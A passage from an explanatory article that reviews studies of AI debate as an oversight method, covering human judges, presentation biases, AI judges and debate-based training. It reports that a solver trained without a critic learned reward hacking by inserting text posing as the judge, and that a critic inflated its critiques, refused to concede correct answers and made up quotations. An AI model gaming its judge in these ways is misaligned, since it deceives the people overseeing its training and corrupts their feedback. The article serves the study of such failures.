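| Low | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

As in the later experiment, debate kept people from abandoning right answers, but it didn't clearly help them correct more wrong answers than a single adviser did. The low-confidence row is probably closest to the rheumatologist's situation, and a single adviser did the most harm there.

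The detailed results show that a single adviser can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and about 63% where it was wrong. In 140 sessions, a wrong adviser contradicted a participant who had started with the right answer, and about half of these participants gave up the right answer.

Debate also made people's confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Somebody who is 80% confident scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if right and 0.64 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline. After consultancy, in which they heard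 only one adviser, they scored 0.335, worse than if they had reported 50% every time.

In the experiments on scientific topics, judges' confidence was also a somewhat useful sign of their accuracy. Judges who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

### When presentation decides the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked whether the way an AI presents its case can sway the judge regardless of the evidence. Each of the 369 participants read one AI debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's presentation.

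These alterations moved verdicts towards the side they favoured by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, the side that spoke first would win 61% of unaltered debates, 69% of debates altered in its favour and 52% of debates altered in its opponent's favour. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers selected altered debates that seemed likely to sway judges.

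Participants who reported having judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and those who said they knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% right against 58%). Reported familiarity with the particular technique made no difference either. Participants who felt most certain were right less than half the time. These results concern expertise in debates and detective stories. A cardiologist judging a debate about heart failure would know facts about the subject itself, an advantage nobody in this study had.

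About 30% of the people who saw an altered debate could identify which side the researchers had altered. They agreed with that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%), because noticing a persuasive technique made them suspicious of whoever used it. But they were no better at finding the culprit, since that side was accusing the right person about half the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

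### Whether the results conflict

The finding about presentation doesn't directly contradict the two studies in which debate helped. Those studies compared people's answers before and after a debate, and compared debate with a single adviser. Liu and colleagues compared debates with other debates, so their results can't show whether a single adviser would have swayed people less. A single adviser might well have swayed people more, because it could use the same techniques with no opponent to answer them.

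Both results can be true, but together they suggest that the benefit of debate is easily lost. If a fair debate raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, a dishonest side that presents its case more skilfully could bring it back down to about 51%. The gain in the COVID-19 study was only 7 points. The effects might cancel out if both sides learned the same techniques and those techniques worked equally well for true and false claims.

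Experiments have produced very different results on how well people judge debates. Judges in the detective study were right about 52% of the time, and did no better when nobody had altered the debate. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who also hadn't read the stories being debated, were right 84% of the time. They could ask questions, see exact quotations from the story, and continue until they were satisfied, with a small penalty for each extra round, whereas participants in the detective study read six fixed statements. The format probably explains much of the difference, though the skill of the human debaters and the choice of stories may also matter.

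Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to debates about science. A doctor can look up whether a trial exists and what it reported, which is much firmer evidence than a suspect's behaviour. But a doctor who is short of time may not check, and would then have to judge by the presentation alone.

### Debate as a training method

Irving's group meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate during training, so an AI would have to judge most of them. The weak results for AI judges on scientific topics therefore concern developers as well as users.

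Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger AI answered programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was right. The judge always saw the answer and the stronger AI's defence of it, and in some cases it also saw the opinion of a critic, which was free to agree or disagree.

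The critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested. It raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by between 7 and 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In the cases it judged correctly, one of these judges had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

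That second result is a warning for people too. A rheumatologist who asks another AI to criticise a summary will usually have the advantage of a critic with more knowledge of cardiology than they have. But the criticism may also make them feel that somebody has already checked the summary.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Someone who wants a second opinion on an AI's answer may therefore get most of what debate offers from a single critique. Elasky and colleagues point out that they tested only five pairings, and only on code and logic, where they could check every answer. They also didn't train any models, so they can't show that better judging would lead to better answers.

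*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment that did train models, on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means learning to score well without getting better at the task. The Google DeepMind team trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right without being given the correct answers, and any reward the solver lost went to the critic.

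When the researchers left out the critic, the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

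Two points is a small gain, but it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse. Developers without an answer key can't tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't make it worse if they train for too long.

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early tests it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. The limit worked, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. By late in training, the critic seldom conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to, and sometimes attacked ambiguous wording in the problem instead. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations.

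The team names its choice of subject, mathematics, as an important limitation. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and in fields without them, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Research summaries are closer to those fields. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak performance.

### What an opponent could add to a summary of research

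When an AI makes a claim about a whole body of research, debate would help most by exposing what the claim leaves out. The opposing AI can name a missing trial, and anyone can then look up whether it exists. The rheumatologist could learn of that trial without a cardiologist's list or a librarian's second search.

The opponent can point out an omitted trial only if it finds that trial. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, even though they could read the whole story. A medical literature is far larger than one story. If the opponent is a second copy of the same system, it would probably miss the same trials, and the judge might be reassured by its silence.

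A missing study is weak evidence that a summary is bad, because nearly every summary leaves something out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined opponent can name a missing study for 95% of bad summaries and 80% of good ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a summary is good should drop only to 46% if the opponent names one, but rise to 80% if the opponent finds none. An objection from a critic trained to win would be even less informative, because such a critic would object to good summaries almost as often as to bad ones.

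The judge therefore has to decide how much the missing study matters. In the rheumatologist's example, the AI concluded that the drug probably doesn't reduce deaths in people over eighty. The opposing AI names a trial in which fewer patients on the drug died. The first AI replies that this trial used a dose nobody prescribes. The rheumatologist can confirm both facts in a few minutes by reading the trial's abstract and looking up the usual dose. This is better than the original summary, which might have mentioned neither fact.

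But suppose the opponent answers that the higher dose should make no difference, because the drug's effect levels off well below it. The first AI disagrees and cites a laboratory study. The rheumatologist has to weigh two arguments about heart-failure pharmacology, still knows little about the subject, and is likely to prefer whichever argument is better written. But the rheumatologist at least knows from the debate what to ask a cardiologist, who could probably settle the point in a short phone call.
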